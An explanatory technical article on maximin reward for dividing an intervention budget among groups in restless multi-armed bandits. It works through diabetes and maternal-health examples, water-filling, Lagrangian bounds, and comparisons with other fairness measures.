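# Maximin reward: dividing a shared budget among groups of bandit arms by the worst-off group

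## Restless bandits, groups and a shared budget

Maximin reward is an objective for dividing a limited supply of interventions among groups of people whose condition changes over time. The planner chooses the division that makes the worst-off group's expected outcome as high as possible. Economists have long studied such rules for dividing goods. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule to the restless bandit, a planning model for a decision-maker who has many cases to look after and can act on only a few at a time.

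The motivating case is a digital health programme for people with diabetes. Each month the programme can send out three continuous blood-sugar monitors, and its patients fall into three groups. Quick responders are comfortable with the technology, and their blood sugar drops soon after they get a monitor. Slow responders also benefit, but need a monitor for roughly twice as long to reach a healthy level. Self-managers dislike the technology and are well motivated without it, so their blood sugar drops whether or not they get a monitor.

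### Arms, states and actions

Each patient in the model is an *arm*, a term that comes from a slot machine, or "bandit", with several arms to pull. In the classic problem, a planner works on one project, or arm, at a time, and the others do not change until their turn comes. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces how Peter Whittle dropped that assumption in the 1980s and studied "restless" projects, which can change while nobody works on them. Patients are restless in this sense because their blood sugar changes from month to month whether or not the programme sends them anything.

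An arm is always in one of a fixed list of *states*. The diabetes model of Killian and colleagues records whether a patient is engaged with the programme, merely using the app, or has dropped out permanently, and whether the patient's HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over about three months, is below 8. Each month the planner takes one of two *actions* on each arm, intervening or leaving it alone. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of moving from one state to another under each action. For a patient whose HbA1c is too high, insurance records suggest a 7 or 8% chance of getting below 8 the following month without a response to an intervention. The model raises that chance by a quarter for patients aged 30 to 44 who do respond and by three quarters for those aged 55 to 64. Those increases are assumptions, because public data on digital programmes were lacking.

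Every state has a *reward*, a number that measures how good it is for a patient to be in that state. A planner who cares only about blood sugar can score 1 for each patient below 8 and 0 for everyone else, or can give engagement some weight if keeping people in the programme also matters. The *horizon* H is the number of rounds over which the planner adds up rewards. The *budget* B is the number of arms the planner may act on in each round, which is three in this example.

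Health workers have used the same model outside simulations. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scheduled calls to pregnant women and new mothers in India from 2022 and served more than 350,000 of them. Each arm is a mother enrolled in a service of automated health messages. She counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The action is a live call from a health worker, and the budget is the number of calls the staff can make that week.

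### Total reward and the value of a group's budget

The usual aim in a restless bandit is the total-reward objective, which philosophers would recognise as utilitarian. The planner looks for a policy, meaning a rule that picks arms in light of everyone's current state, that maximises

E[ sum over rounds t = 0, …, H−1 of the sum over all arms n of R(state of arm n at t) ]

while acting on at most B arms per round. E stands for the expected value, since transitions are partly a matter of chance. Group membership appears nowhere in this formula.

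The planner gives each group g a fixed share b_g of the budget, with the shares adding up to B. The *group value* V_g(b_g) is the highest expected total reward that group g can reach over the horizon when the planner may act on at most b_g of its arms per round. A larger share never lowers the group value, because the planner can leave the extra actions unused. With fixed shares, the planner can't move a monitor from one group to another when a patient's state changes, so the sum of the group values is at most the best expected total reward from a single pooled budget.

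In an invented version of the diabetes case, each group has ten patients, the horizon is twelve months, and the reward is one point for every month a patient spends below 8. Without monitors, the quick and the slow responders would each collect 20 healthy months as a group. Each monitor assigned per month adds 30 healthy months for the quick responders and 15 for the slow ones. The self-managers collect 60 with or without monitors.

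| Monitors per month (quick / slow / self-managers) | Quick responders | Slow responders | Self-managers | Total | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 / 0 | 110 | 20 | 60 | 190 | 20 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 50 | 35 | 60 | 145 | 35 |
| 1 / 2 / 0 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 160 | 50 |

Maximizing total reward gives the allocation 3 / 0 / 0. Slow responders get no monitor in any month, although each monitor would have been of real benefit to them.

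### Why planners rank arms instead of solving the problem

Nobody has a fast method for finding the best policy exactly. The budget applies to all the arms together, so the planner has to consider their states jointly, and 100 arms with two states each have more than 10^30 joint states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof holds even when the arms move predictably, with one rule for the arm the planner picks and another for the rest. Computing a group value exactly is also hard, because each group is itself a smaller restless bandit.

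In practice most planners use a shortcut that Whittle proposed. He relaxed the budget so that the planner has to meet it only on average, and in effect put a penalty on every action. The planner can then consider each arm separately and act on it whenever the expected long-run gain exceeds the penalty. The *Whittle index* of an arm in its present state is the penalty at which acting and not acting are equally good. (Whittle framed it as a subsidy for leaving the arm alone, which is equivalent.) Each round, the planner computes the index of every arm and acts on the B arms with the highest indices.

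The method requires indexability, which means that the set of states in which it is best to do nothing never shrinks as the charge rises. Even then, the result is an approximation, though usually a very good one. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that the average reward per arm approaches the optimum as the number of arms and the budget grow in proportion, provided a stability condition holds. They also constructed a case where it fails, but in their numerical work such cases appeared to be extremely rare and the losses tiny.

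Field evidence from India also favours ranking. Verma and colleagues report that in a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, scheduling calls by Whittle index cut the cumulative loss of engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The evidence that ranking beat rotation was weaker, with a p-value of about 0.1. The results also depend heavily on how well the planner knows the transition probabilities. In a later trial, two index policies trained in different ways on past data reduced the loss by 10% and 31%. All these figures are averages over the mothers in each trial arm, so they do not show how the benefit varied across groups of mothers.

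### How a small difference in response becomes exclusion

Ranking arms by index and acting only on those above a cut-off turns small differences in the index into large differences in treatment. Killian and colleagues illustrate this with a test case of 100 arms in five groups, where each arm is either in a good state, worth 1 per round, or a bad state, worth 0. In groups A, B and C, a bad-state arm recovers with probability 0.05 if the planner leaves it alone. If the planner acts, the probability is 0.99 in A, 0.95 in B and 0.90 in C. Without help, a good-state arm stays good for another round with probability 0.35 in A, 0.10 in B and 0.05 in C. In groups D and E, an arm is in the good state next round with probability 0.4 whatever the planner does.

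One can calculate the Whittle index for the long-run average reward by hand from these probabilities. In group C, an action raises the next round's chance of the good state by 0.85 and has no effect after that, so the index of a bad-state arm is 0.85. In group A, the immediate gain is 0.94, and part of it carries over because good states last longer there. Dividing 0.94 by 1 − (0.35 − 0.05) gives an index of about 1.34. The same calculation gives 0.95 for group B, and the index is zero for groups D and E.

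Suppose the planner can now act on 20 arms per round, with 25 arms in A, 25 in B and 5 in C. In an average round, about 10 arms in A and 14 in B are in the bad state, and all of them outrank every arm in C, so the budget runs out before the planner reaches C. Arms in C are in the good state about 5% of the time, compared with 60% in A and 44% in B. Moving one action per round from B to C would raise C to 22% and lower B to 40%. A planner who maximises the total cannot make this change, because it would lower the total by about a tenth of a point per round, out of roughly 44.

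A short horizon does not help group C. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that the index of a two-state arm shrinks as the end approaches, down to the gain from one round. For arms in the bad state, that gain is 0.94 in group A, 0.90 in B and 0.85 in C, so the order of the groups does not change.

Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, found similar exclusion in a simulation with 100 arms, 10 actions per round and 1,000 rounds. A Whittle policy never acted on almost half the arms, while 30% of the arms received more than 50 actions each. Li and Varakantham also point out that a neglected arm can drift into a state where an intervention achieves little, which lowers its index and gives the planner even less reason to choose it. The diabetes model contains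 an extreme form of this, because a patient who drops out never returns. Without intervention, roughly 10% of patients leave each month, so only about 28% would remain after a year. With an intervention every month, the assumed dropout rate is 3% or less a month, so at least 69% would remain.

### Guaranteeing a chance, or looking at outcomes

One response is to guarantee everyone some access. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, require that every arm have at least a fixed, positive probability of receiving the intervention in each round. Their planner chooses the probabilities that give the highest total reward subject to that floor, then uses them to draw the round's recipients at random. Li and Varakantham instead require the planner to act on each arm, or on each region or community, at least η times in every window of L rounds. Their planner follows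 the Whittle ranking until some arm is about to miss its minimum, then replaces the lowest-ranked choice with that arm. In their simulation η was 2 and L was 50, so meeting the minimums could take up to 200 of the 500 actions in each window.

Herlihy and colleagues chose access over outcomes because a planner controls who receives an intervention but only indirectly influences what happens next. Patients also differ widely in how readily they stick to a treatment, so insisting on equal results could greatly reduce total welfare. They add that clinicians find it distressing to deny someone a useful treatment outright, and that a patient with no prospect of help has little reason to take part.

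A floor can waste interventions because it guarantees them regardless of their effect. In the diabetes programme, equal shares send one monitor a month to the self-managers, who would have improved anyway. As the table shows, moving that monitor to the slow responders raises their value from 35 to 50 and harms nobody, so equal shares are worse here even for someone who cares only about the worst-off group. In the test case with 100 arms, groups D and E hold 45 of them, and equal chances would direct nine of the twenty actions per round to people whose prospects do not change. A lower floor wastes fewer actions but also gives less protection. With a guaranteed chance of 5% per round and nothing beyond it, group C would be in the good state only about 9% of the time.

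The second response, which Killian and colleagues call equity as opposed to equality, is therefore to work out what each group needs to do well and divide the budget accordingly. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, make the same distinction for jobs with deadlines, such as charging electric cars at a station. Their "input fairness" guarantees each class of users a share of the service, and their "outcome fairness" guarantees a share of jobs finished on time. A class whose cars arrive emptier and leave sooner can receive its full share of charging and still miss most of its deadlines.

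Targeting outcomes also has a problem, as one of their own examples shows. The jobs in its disadvantaged class need 7 to 12 rounds of service but expire within 5, so no schedule could finish any of them. A planner who guaranteed that class a completion rate could not deliver it, and one who kept sending it resources until it caught up would never stop.

A planner who looks at outcomes therefore still has to decide how to weigh one group's result against another's. Killian and colleagues express that decision as a function f of the group values, and the planner chooses the slices b_g that maximize f(V_1, V_2, …). If f is the sum, the best split in the diabetes case is again 3 / 0 / 0. Maximin reward sets f to the lowest group value, and the best split on the invented numbers is then 1 / 2 / 0.

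## The maximin reward objective and how it is computed

Killian and colleagues write maximin reward as an optimisation problem with one extra number, r, which acts as a floor under the group values. The planner chooses the shares b_g and the floor r so as to

maximise r

subject to V_g(b_g) ≥ r for every group g, with the shares b_g adding up to B.

For any split, r can be at most the lowest group value, so the best r is the highest minimum that any split can achieve. In the diabetes example, the best r is 50, because a floor of 51 would require two monitors a month for the quick responders and three for the slow ones, and the programme has only three in total. The groups in that example are the same size. When sizes differ, Killian and colleagues divide each group's value by the number of arms in the group.

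The problem has two levels. At the outer level, the planner divides the budget among the groups. At the inner level, the planner solves an ordinary restless bandit problem within each group to get the group's value. The inner problem maximises the group's total reward, so the maximin objective protects groups but not their individual members.

In the general formula, b_g is a list of H budgets, one per round, and the groups' budgets must add up to B in every round. The algorithm searches only splits in which each group keeps the same share throughout. This restriction can matter when the budget is small. With one monitor a month and two groups, a fixed split leaves one group without a monitor all year, while alternating between the groups could serve both.

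### Water-filling

If the planner can compute group values, a simple procedure called water-filling finds the best fixed split:

1. Give every group a share of zero and compute its value.
2. Find the group with the lowest value.
3. Add one unit to that group's share and recompute its value. The other values stay as they were.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all B units are gone.

Killian and colleagues compare objectives on a small example with a total budget of two units and two groups, whose values at budget b are V_1(b) = 2b + 1 and V_2(b) = 4(b + 1). With no budget, the values are (1, 4). Group 1 is lower, so it gets the first unit, and the values become (3, 4). Group 1 is still lower, so it also gets the second unit, which gives (5, 4). There are only three possible splits, so the answer can be checked directly.

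| Units (group 1 / group 2) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 / 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 / 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

The second unit adds two points to group 1 but raises the minimum by only one, from 3 to 4, because group 2 becomes the worst-off group. The same unit would have added four points to group 2. Water-filling does not account for this difference because it allocates each unit based on how well off the groups are, regardless of how much they would gain.

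### Why water-filling finds the best minimum

The proof uses only the fact that more budget never lowers a group's value. Let r* be the highest minimum group value that any fixed split can reach. For each group g, let m_g be the smallest share that brings its value to at least r*. Some split of the budget B reaches r*, and in that split each group g has at least m_g units, so the m_g sum to at most B.

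While any group is below r*, the procedure gives the next unit to the lowest group. That group is also below r*, so it holds fewer than m_g units before receiving the unit and at most m_g afterward. Therefore, no group receives more than its m_g until every group has reached r*. If the budget ran out with some group still short, that group would hold fewer than m_g units and every other group would hold at most its own m_g. The planner would then have spent less than the sum of the m_g, and hence less than B, which contradicts the budget having run out. Every group therefore reaches r*, and allocating any leftover units cannot bring a group back below it.

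Greedy methods are less dependable for maximizing the total. Suppose group A has values 0, 0 and 10 with zero, one and two units, and group B has values 5, 6 and 7. If a planner assigns two units one at a time, always choosing the largest immediate gain, both go to B for a total of 7. Giving both to A would yield 15. Water-filling does this because A is still at 0 after the first unit, and it achieves the highest possible minimum, 5.

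Network engineers use a procedure of the same name to divide link capacity. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) illustrates it with two data flows. The first has its own link of capacity 7, the second has its own link of capacity 3, and both then pass through a shared link of capacity 8. The procedure raises both rates together until each reaches 3, which fills the second flow's own link. It then holds the second rate at 3 and raises the first to 5, which fills the shared link.

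The bandit version has no freezing step. Suppose the diabetes programme had six monitors a month instead of three. The first five would bring the quick responders to 80 and the slow responders to 65. The self-managers would then be the lowest group, at 60, so the sixth monitor and every later one would go to them and change nothing. The minimum of 60 is still the best possible, because no number of monitors can lift the self-managers above it. With freezing, the sixth monitor would have gone to the slow responders and raised them to 80. The maximin formula gives both outcomes the same score, but leximin also compares the second-lowest groups, so it ranks the outcome with freezing higher.

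### Replacing the group value with a bound

Steps 1 and 3 call for group values, which are too hard to compute exactly, so Killian and colleagues run water-filling on an upper bound instead. The bound, L_g(b), comes from a *Lagrangian relaxation*, which removes the cap on actions and charges for each action:

L_g(b) = minimum over prices λ_0, …, λ_{H−1} ≥ 0 of [ sum over arms n in group g of V_n(λ) + b × (λ_0 + … + λ_{H−1}) ]

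Here λ_t is the penalty for each action in round t. V_n(λ) is the highest expected reward, after subtracting penalties, that the planner can get from arm n alone. The last term adds back the penalty for b actions in every round. Whittle's relaxation uses the same penalty in all rounds, but Niño-Mora notes that a separate penalty for each round gives a tighter bound.

L_g(b) is never less than V_g(b). Under any set of prices, a policy that respects the cap is charged for at most b actions per round and credited with the price of b actions, so it ends up with at least its original reward. A planner without the cap can do at least as well. Every set of prices therefore gives an upper bound on V_g(b), and L_g(b) is the smallest of these bounds. By linear programming duality, L_g(b) also equals the best reward available to a planner who has to meet the budget only on average in each round.

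In the same formula, the expression in brackets is a straight line in b when the prices are fixed. Its slope is the sum of the prices, so it never falls. L_g is the minimum of many such lines, so it is weakly increasing and concave, meaning that each extra unit of b adds no more than the one before. Killian and colleagues prove concavity using indexability, which this argument does not need.

The true group value need not be concave in the budget. Suppose three patients each need visits on two particular days: Ann on Monday and Tuesday, Ben on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Cara on Monday and Wednesday. Each course is worth one point if completed and nothing otherwise. With one visit a day, the nurse can complete only one course, because any two patients have a day in common. With two visits a day, the nurse can complete all three. The group value is therefore 0, 1 and 3 for budgets of zero,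 one and two visits a day.

If the relaxation sets the price of a visit at half a point, the charge for a full course equals its reward. The patients then contribute nothing after charges, and the refund over three days is 1.5b, so the relaxation gives 0, 1.5 and 3 for b = 0, 1 and 2. No other prices give a tighter bound at these budgets. The value 1.5 corresponds to a planner who treats each patient with probability one half, which takes one visit a day on average.

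### What a guarantee computed on the bound is worth

Water-filling on L_g maximizes the lowest L_g across groups, since L_g never falls as the budget grows. This maximized minimum is r_L. No group's value V_g exceeds its bound L_g, so no fixed split can bring the worst-off group above r_L. If L_g exceeds V_g by at most ε in every group, the worst-off group can reach at least r_L − ε under the chosen split, which is within ε of the best possible minimum.

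The gap can also change which group appears worst off. For example, suppose one group is Ann, Ben and Cara, and a second is three patients who each recover with probability 0.4 whether or not a nurse visits. The second group's value is always 1.2, and its bound is exact. If there are two visits a day, water-filling on the true values gives both to the first group, which raises its value to 3 and leaves a minimum of 1.2. Water-filling on the bounds gives the first group one visit, after which its bound is 1.5 but its true value is only 1. The second group then appears worst off and gets the other visit, which doesn't help it. The minimum is therefore 1 instead of 1.2.

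Killian and colleagues prove that the gap between the bound L_g(b) and the true value V_g(b) is at most (N − b)H for a group of N arms. They assume that all the arms in the group have the same transition probabilities and starting state, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In their proof, L_g(b) is at most the reward from acting on all N arms in every round, and V_g(b) is at least the reward from picking b arms at the start and acting on those same arms in every round. These two rewards differ by N − b times the amount that constant intervention adds to one arm's reward, and that amount is at most H.

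For 100 arms, 20 actions per round and 20 rounds, the formula gives 80 × 20 = 1,600. The most the group could collect is 2,000, so a computed value of 1,600 or less guarantees nothing. The formula is also largest at b = 0, even though the same proof shows that the gap there is zero. The assumption of identical arms fails in most real programmes; for example, patients of the same age and sex still start with different blood sugar levels.

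The true gap is often far smaller than the formula allows. In group C of the five-group test case, an action has the same effect in every state, so each unit of budget adds the same amount to the group value and the relaxation is exact. For that group's five arms, with one action per round and 20 rounds, the formula still allows a gap of 80 points out of 100.

Other work on restless bandits gives better guarantees for large groups. *Restless Bandits with Many Arms* (Zhang and Frazier, 2021) keeps the horizon and the share of arms acted on fixed while N grows. Its argument implies that the gap grows no faster than the square root of N, so the gap per arm shrinks towards zero.

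*Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives an explicit limit that also covers groups made up of several types of arm. For identical two-state arms with rewards up to 1, the limit is (H²/4) × (√(2N) + 20). With 100 arms and 20 rounds, that is about 3,400, which is worse than the 1,600 above. With 10,000 arms and 2,000 actions per round, it is about 16,000 out of a possible 200,000, compared with 160,000 from (N − b)H.

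Narasimha and Gast (2025), in *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, handle arms that all differ from one another by repeatedly solving the relaxed problem a few rounds ahead and acting on the answer. In the long run, the shortfall per arm is of order 1/√N, provided the effect of the arms' starting states fades quickly enough. None of these results guarantees much for a group of five arms, though a small group may be the one that most needs a guarantee.

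The policy is a second source of error. V_g is defined for the best possible policy within the group, whereas Killian and colleagues act on the b_g arms with the highest Whittle indices. Ghosh and colleagues show that this can perform badly even when the arms are indexable. In their example, half the patients are "reliable" and stay in a health programme as long as a health worker calls them every round. The other half are "greedy" and leave after one engaged round, whether or not they are called. An engaged round is worth slightly more for a greedy patient, so the first call to a greedy patient has the higher index.

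There are enough calls for half the patients. The Whittle policy uses the first round's calls on the greedy patients, and the reliable ones drop out for good. As the weight on future rewards approaches the weight on present ones, the ratio of the best possible reward to the Whittle reward grows without limit. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a milder version, in which patients who have left can return. Over 20 rounds, the Whittle policy collected 7.41 points, while another policy collected at least 9.11.

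A planner who wants to promise a group some minimum reward should therefore simulate the policy that the programme will use. Up to sampling error and mistakes in the model, the group can reach the simulated average, whereas it may not be able to reach L_g.

### Running cost

Water-filling computes one value per group at the start and one more for each unit of budget, so it solves |G| + B inner problems, where |G| is the number of groups and B is the budget. Killian and colleagues' diabetes simulation had six groups and a budget of 75 actions per round, which gives 81 inner problems. There are about 24 million ways to split that budget among the groups.

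Solving the inner problem takes most of the computing time. Solving the relaxation as a linear program takes time roughly proportional to N²S²H², where S is the number of states per arm. Each diabetes patient has 54 states, because the model also records engagement over the previous two months to allow for the delay before an intervention affects HbA1c. For a group of N = 50 patients and H = 20 rounds, N²S²H² is about 3 billion.

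Killian and colleagues used a shortcut in their experiments. They sorted the arms by current Whittle index, set one price for all rounds halfway between the b-th and (b+1)-th highest indices, and computed each arm's value at that price. The running time grows as N log(N) × S × H, which is about 300,000 in the same case. These figures leave out constant factors, so they only indicate how the two methods scale.

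The shortcut is faster but less accurate. Any price gives an upper bound, but the shortcut does not search for the price that gives the lowest bound, and its estimate can even fall when the budget rises. Suppose a group has a horizon of 20 rounds, and acting in the first round is worth 10 points for one patient and 1 point for each of several others, with nothing to gain from acting later. With a budget of one, the price is 5.5 and the estimate is 4.5 + 20 × 5.5 = 114.5. With a budget of two, the price is 1 and the estimate is 9 + 2 × 20 × 1 = 49. The true values are 10 and 11, which the relaxation with a separate price for each round gives exactly. The optimality proof for water-filling assumes that values never fall as the budget rises, so it does not cover the shortcut. Programmes whose patients can benefit in any round will be less extreme than this example.

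### Other objectives with similar names

Killian and colleagues call the objective "minimax reward" in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they use "maximin", which correctly describes their formula. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) also uses the name "minimax reward". Literally, minimax reward would mean making the highest group value as low as possible. In the diabetes case, sending all three monitors to the self-managers would then be as good as any other split, because the highest value is 60 and no split can lower it.

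Robust planning also considers a worst case, but over transition probabilities rather than groups. Planners estimate these probabilities from limited data, and a robust maximin planner picks the policy with the highest total reward under the least favourable probabilities that the data allow. Killian, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Planning over Restless Groups*, use a related criterion for the calls to mothers in India. For each possible set of probabilities, they define regret as the best policy's reward minus the chosen policy's reward, and they minimise the largest regret. They treat the task as a game between the planner and an adversary who chooses the probabilities. They also group the mothers, but only because pooling similar mothers makes the computation manageable.

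A robust plan can leave a group with nothing. Suppose the diabetes programme is unsure whether a monitor adds 30 healthy months for the quick responders or only 20. Both figures are higher than the 15 months a monitor adds for the slow responders, so giving all three monitors to the quick responders has the highest total under both models and a regret of zero. Uncertainty about the model therefore gives the planner no reason to give the slow responders a monitor.

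*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) compares groups and traces its objective to the philosopher John Rawls. An arm is an option, such as a treatment, that several groups may be able to use. Nobody knows at first how well each option works, so someone has to try the inferior ones to find out. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not using its own best option from the start, and the aim is to keep the largest group regret small. If every option is open to every group, the groups can share results and divide the trials of inferior options evenly, and the worst-case regret per group falls by a factor of the square root of the number of groups.

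A group can have low regret and still have a poor outcome. If the best available treatment works for 90% of one group and 30% of another, and both groups use it from the first round, both have zero regret. Maximin reward would still give priority to the second group as long as its value was lower.

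## What is compared across groups

The treatment example shows that the worst-off group depends on the measure used. A planner dividing a budget can choose from at least four measures, all based on the group value V_g(b_g). Some compare it with V_g(0), the group's value with no budget, or with V_g(B), its value with the whole budget.

- The level version makes the lowest V_g(b_g) as high as possible. This is maximin reward as Killian and colleagues define it.
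- The gain version makes the lowest V_g(b_g) − V_g(0) as high as possible.
- The share version makes the lowest V_g(b_g) / V_g(B) as high as possible.
- The shortfall version makes the largest V_g(B) − V_g(b_g) as low as possible.

Suppose the planner can divide 4 units of budget between two groups in any proportion. Group 1 has value 2 + b_1 and group 2 has value 4 + 2b_2, so group 2 starts higher and gains twice as much value from each unit. With the whole budget, group 1 would reach 6 and group 2 would reach 12. Giving more budget to one group leaves less for the other, so under each version the best split gives both groups the same score.

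| Version | Condition for equal scores | Units (group 1 / group 2) | Values (group 1 / group 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 + b_1 = 12 − 2b_1 | 3.33 / 0.67 | 5.33 / 5.33 | 10.67 |
| Gain | b_1 = 8 − 2b_1 | 2.67 / 1.33 | 4.67 / 6.67 | 11.33 |
| Share | (2 + b_1)/6 = (12 − 2b_1)/12 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 12 |
| Shortfall | 4 − b_1 = 2b_1 | 1.33 / 2.67 | 3.33 / 9.33 | 12.67 |

The gain and shortfall versions treat a more responsive group in opposite ways. Group 2 needs half as much budget as group 1 to make the same gain, so equalizing gains gives it half as much budget. It also loses twice as much for each unit of budget it lacks, so equalizing shortfalls gives it twice as much budget as group 1.

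### The moral claim behind each measure

The level version reflects the view that the people who fare worst should be helped first, regardless of why they fare worst or how much the help achieves. To apply it, the planner must be able to tell which group's outcome is lower on a common scale. Changing the scale for every group, for instance from months to weeks, makes no difference, but changing it for only one group does. For example, if a more generous rating added 10 points to every outcome in group 2, group 1 would get all 4 units.

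Even with a common scale, the planner has to decide what the scale measures. Killian and colleagues score a diabetes patient as α × engagement + (1 − α) × health, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one group averages 10 engaged months and 4 healthy months a year, and another averages 6 of each. The first group is worse off if α is below one third, and the second is worse off if α is above one third.

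Under the gain version, every group has an equal claim to benefit from the programme, regardless of earlier differences between groups. The planner has to compare improvements across groups but not starting points, so the extra 10 points in group 2 would change nothing. The planner also needs an estimate of how each group would fare without help. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) assumes in its main model that anyone who receives nothing has a utility of zero, which makes level and gain identical. An appendix drops this assumption and evaluates levels.

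In the diabetes case, the gain version rates all splits equally, because the self-managers gain nothing from monitors and the smallest gain is therefore always zero. A leximin planner would then compare the other two groups and choose 1 / 2 / 0, which gives each of them 30 extra healthy months.

The share version entitles each group to the same fraction of what it could have had. It comes from a bargaining rule by the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. In *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) present it as a response to a drawback of maximin, which is that guaranteeing one party a certain level can greatly reduce what the others get, even when that party could not have achieved much on its own.

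Because the share is a ratio, doubling all of one group's scores has no effect, so the planner can compare groups whose outcomes are in different units. Each scale does need a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to group 2 would raise group 1's budget from 2 units to about 2.6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's original rule removes this dependence by first subtracting what each party would have without an agreement. With V_g(0) in that role, the measure becomes

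[V_g(b_g) − V_g(0)] / [V_g(B) − V_g(0)]

and neither change matters. In the worked example this also gives 2 units to each group, because both start at a third of their maximum.

The fill rate, the fraction of a recipient's demand that is met, is a practical example of a share measure. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021) use it as each recipient's utility in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, where they study how a federal agency could ration medical supplies among US states during a pandemic. If one state needs 1,000 ventilators, another needs 100 and the agency has 550, equal fill rates give them 500 and 50. A planner who instead compared the number of ventilators each state received would give the smaller state all 100 and the larger one 450.

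The share version is harder to defend when a group's potential is low because of past neglect. If late diagnosis means that one group can reach at most 10 while another can reach 100, outcomes of 5 and 50 count as equal. The share version can also yield a lower total than the level version. In one example from Nicosia and colleagues, with numbers filled in, two parties share a capacity of 1 and can use it only in blocks of fixed size. One party could use all of it and the other at most 0.91. The level version gives each party 0.5, for a total of 1. The share version gives them 0.51 and 0.47, for a total of 0.98, because this raises the smallest share of a party's maximum from 50% to 51%.

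The shortfall version is based on the idea that no group should have to give up too much for the sake of the others. It requires the groups' scores to have comparable units but not a common zero. If the planner scored group 2 in units half the size, group 2's scores would double, and group 1's budget would fall from 1.33 to 0.8 units under the shortfall version and rise from 2.67 to 3.2 under the gain version.

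Blanchard and Goyal minimise regret, which is also a shortfall, but their groups do not compete for a budget and could all have zero regret. With a shared budget, a group reaches its maximum by using the whole budget, so the groups cannot all reach their maximums unless some need no help. A group that could do very well with the whole budget therefore has a large shortfall, even if it is already better off than the rest.

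On the invented diabetes numbers, the share and shortfall versions both choose 2 / 1 / 0. This leaves the quick responders at 80 healthy months and the slow responders at 35, whereas the level version brings both to 50. The self-managers are always at their own maximum, so the share and shortfall versions give them no priority. If the self-managers were in very poor health and monitors could not help them, those two versions would still give them no priority, but the level version would keep sending them monitors. This is the main efficiency objection to maximin reward.

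### Totals and averages

Comparing group totals makes groups look badly off just for having few arms. Group C in the five-group test case has five arms, so its total cannot exceed 5 points per round, even if every arm is always in the good state. Groups D and E each have at least 20 arms, which spend 40% of their time in the good state, so each group earns at least 8 points per round and ranks above C. Dividing by group size solves this problem for maximin reward but does not change the allocation that maximises Nash welfare.

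Comparing averages treats groups equally regardless of size, but raising a larger group's average by the same amount takes more of the budget. If a monitor adds three healthy months for one patient, the average rises by 0.3 months in a ten-person group and by 0.03 months in a hundred-person group.

Averages also hide differences between members. Suppose five people in a ten-person group have 10 healthy months a year and the other five have none, while everyone in a second group has 4.5. The first group averages 5, so maximin reward gives priority to the second, even though everyone with no healthy months is in the first. Any budget the first group did receive could still go to the members who were already doing well.

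### Where the planner draws the boundaries

Killian and colleagues take the groups as given. In their diabetes simulation, they group patients by age and sex. In their simulation of a maternal health programme, the groups differ in how likely an intervention is to raise a mother's engagement. If the planner defines a group by its weak response, that same weak response will tend to give the group poor outcomes, so giving it priority is a different moral choice from giving priority to an age group.

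The boundaries can determine who counts as worst off even when nobody's outcome changes. Suppose a programme has five patients in each combination of age and sex, with these average healthy months:

| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Men | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If a planner groups patients by sex, the group averages are equal, so the Gini index that Killian and colleagues use to measure inequality is zero. If the planner groups them by age, older patients come first, so older men with 6 healthy months get priority over younger men with 4. The planner can see that older women are worst off only by grouping patients by both sex and age.

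En, Faenza and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, use "fairness gerrymandering" for cases in which a subgroup fares badly even though the group statistics are balanced. The five-group test case shows that this can happen unintentionally. Averaged over the long run, maximin reward gives 7 of the 20 actions per round to group A, 10 to B and 3 to C. Arms in C are then in the good state 56% of the time. If the planner merges B and C and gives the merged group 11 actions, almost all of them go to B, as under the total-reward objective, and C falls back to about 5%. The merged group still averages about 40%, the same as D and E.

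Smaller groups make such neglect easier to see. For any given set of outcomes, splitting a group can lower the minimum average but never raise it, because at least one part does no better than the whole. But if 100 arms are treated as 100 groups, with fixed shares and only 20 actions per round, 80 groups get no actions. A small group's average is also harder to estimate, so the group may look worst off by chance.

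En and colleagues compare individuals instead of groups. They require that, for any two people who arrive in the same batch,

γ × (difference in their expected outcomes) ≤ distance between them

where the distance is a number that expresses how dissimilar the two people are, and a larger γ makes the rule stricter. Identical people must therefore have the same expected outcome. The rule limits the difference between similar people but does not guarantee either of them a good outcome. The planner also has to define the distance, and so must still decide which differences between people justify different treatment.

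### Expected and realised outcomes

Maximin reward compares groups by what the planner expects before the first round. The planner could instead look at which group actually ends up lowest. Manshadi and colleagues distinguish two objectives:

- ex-ante fairness, the lowest of the groups' expected outcomes: min_g E[outcome of g]
- ex-post fairness, the expected value of the lowest outcome: E[min_g outcome of g]

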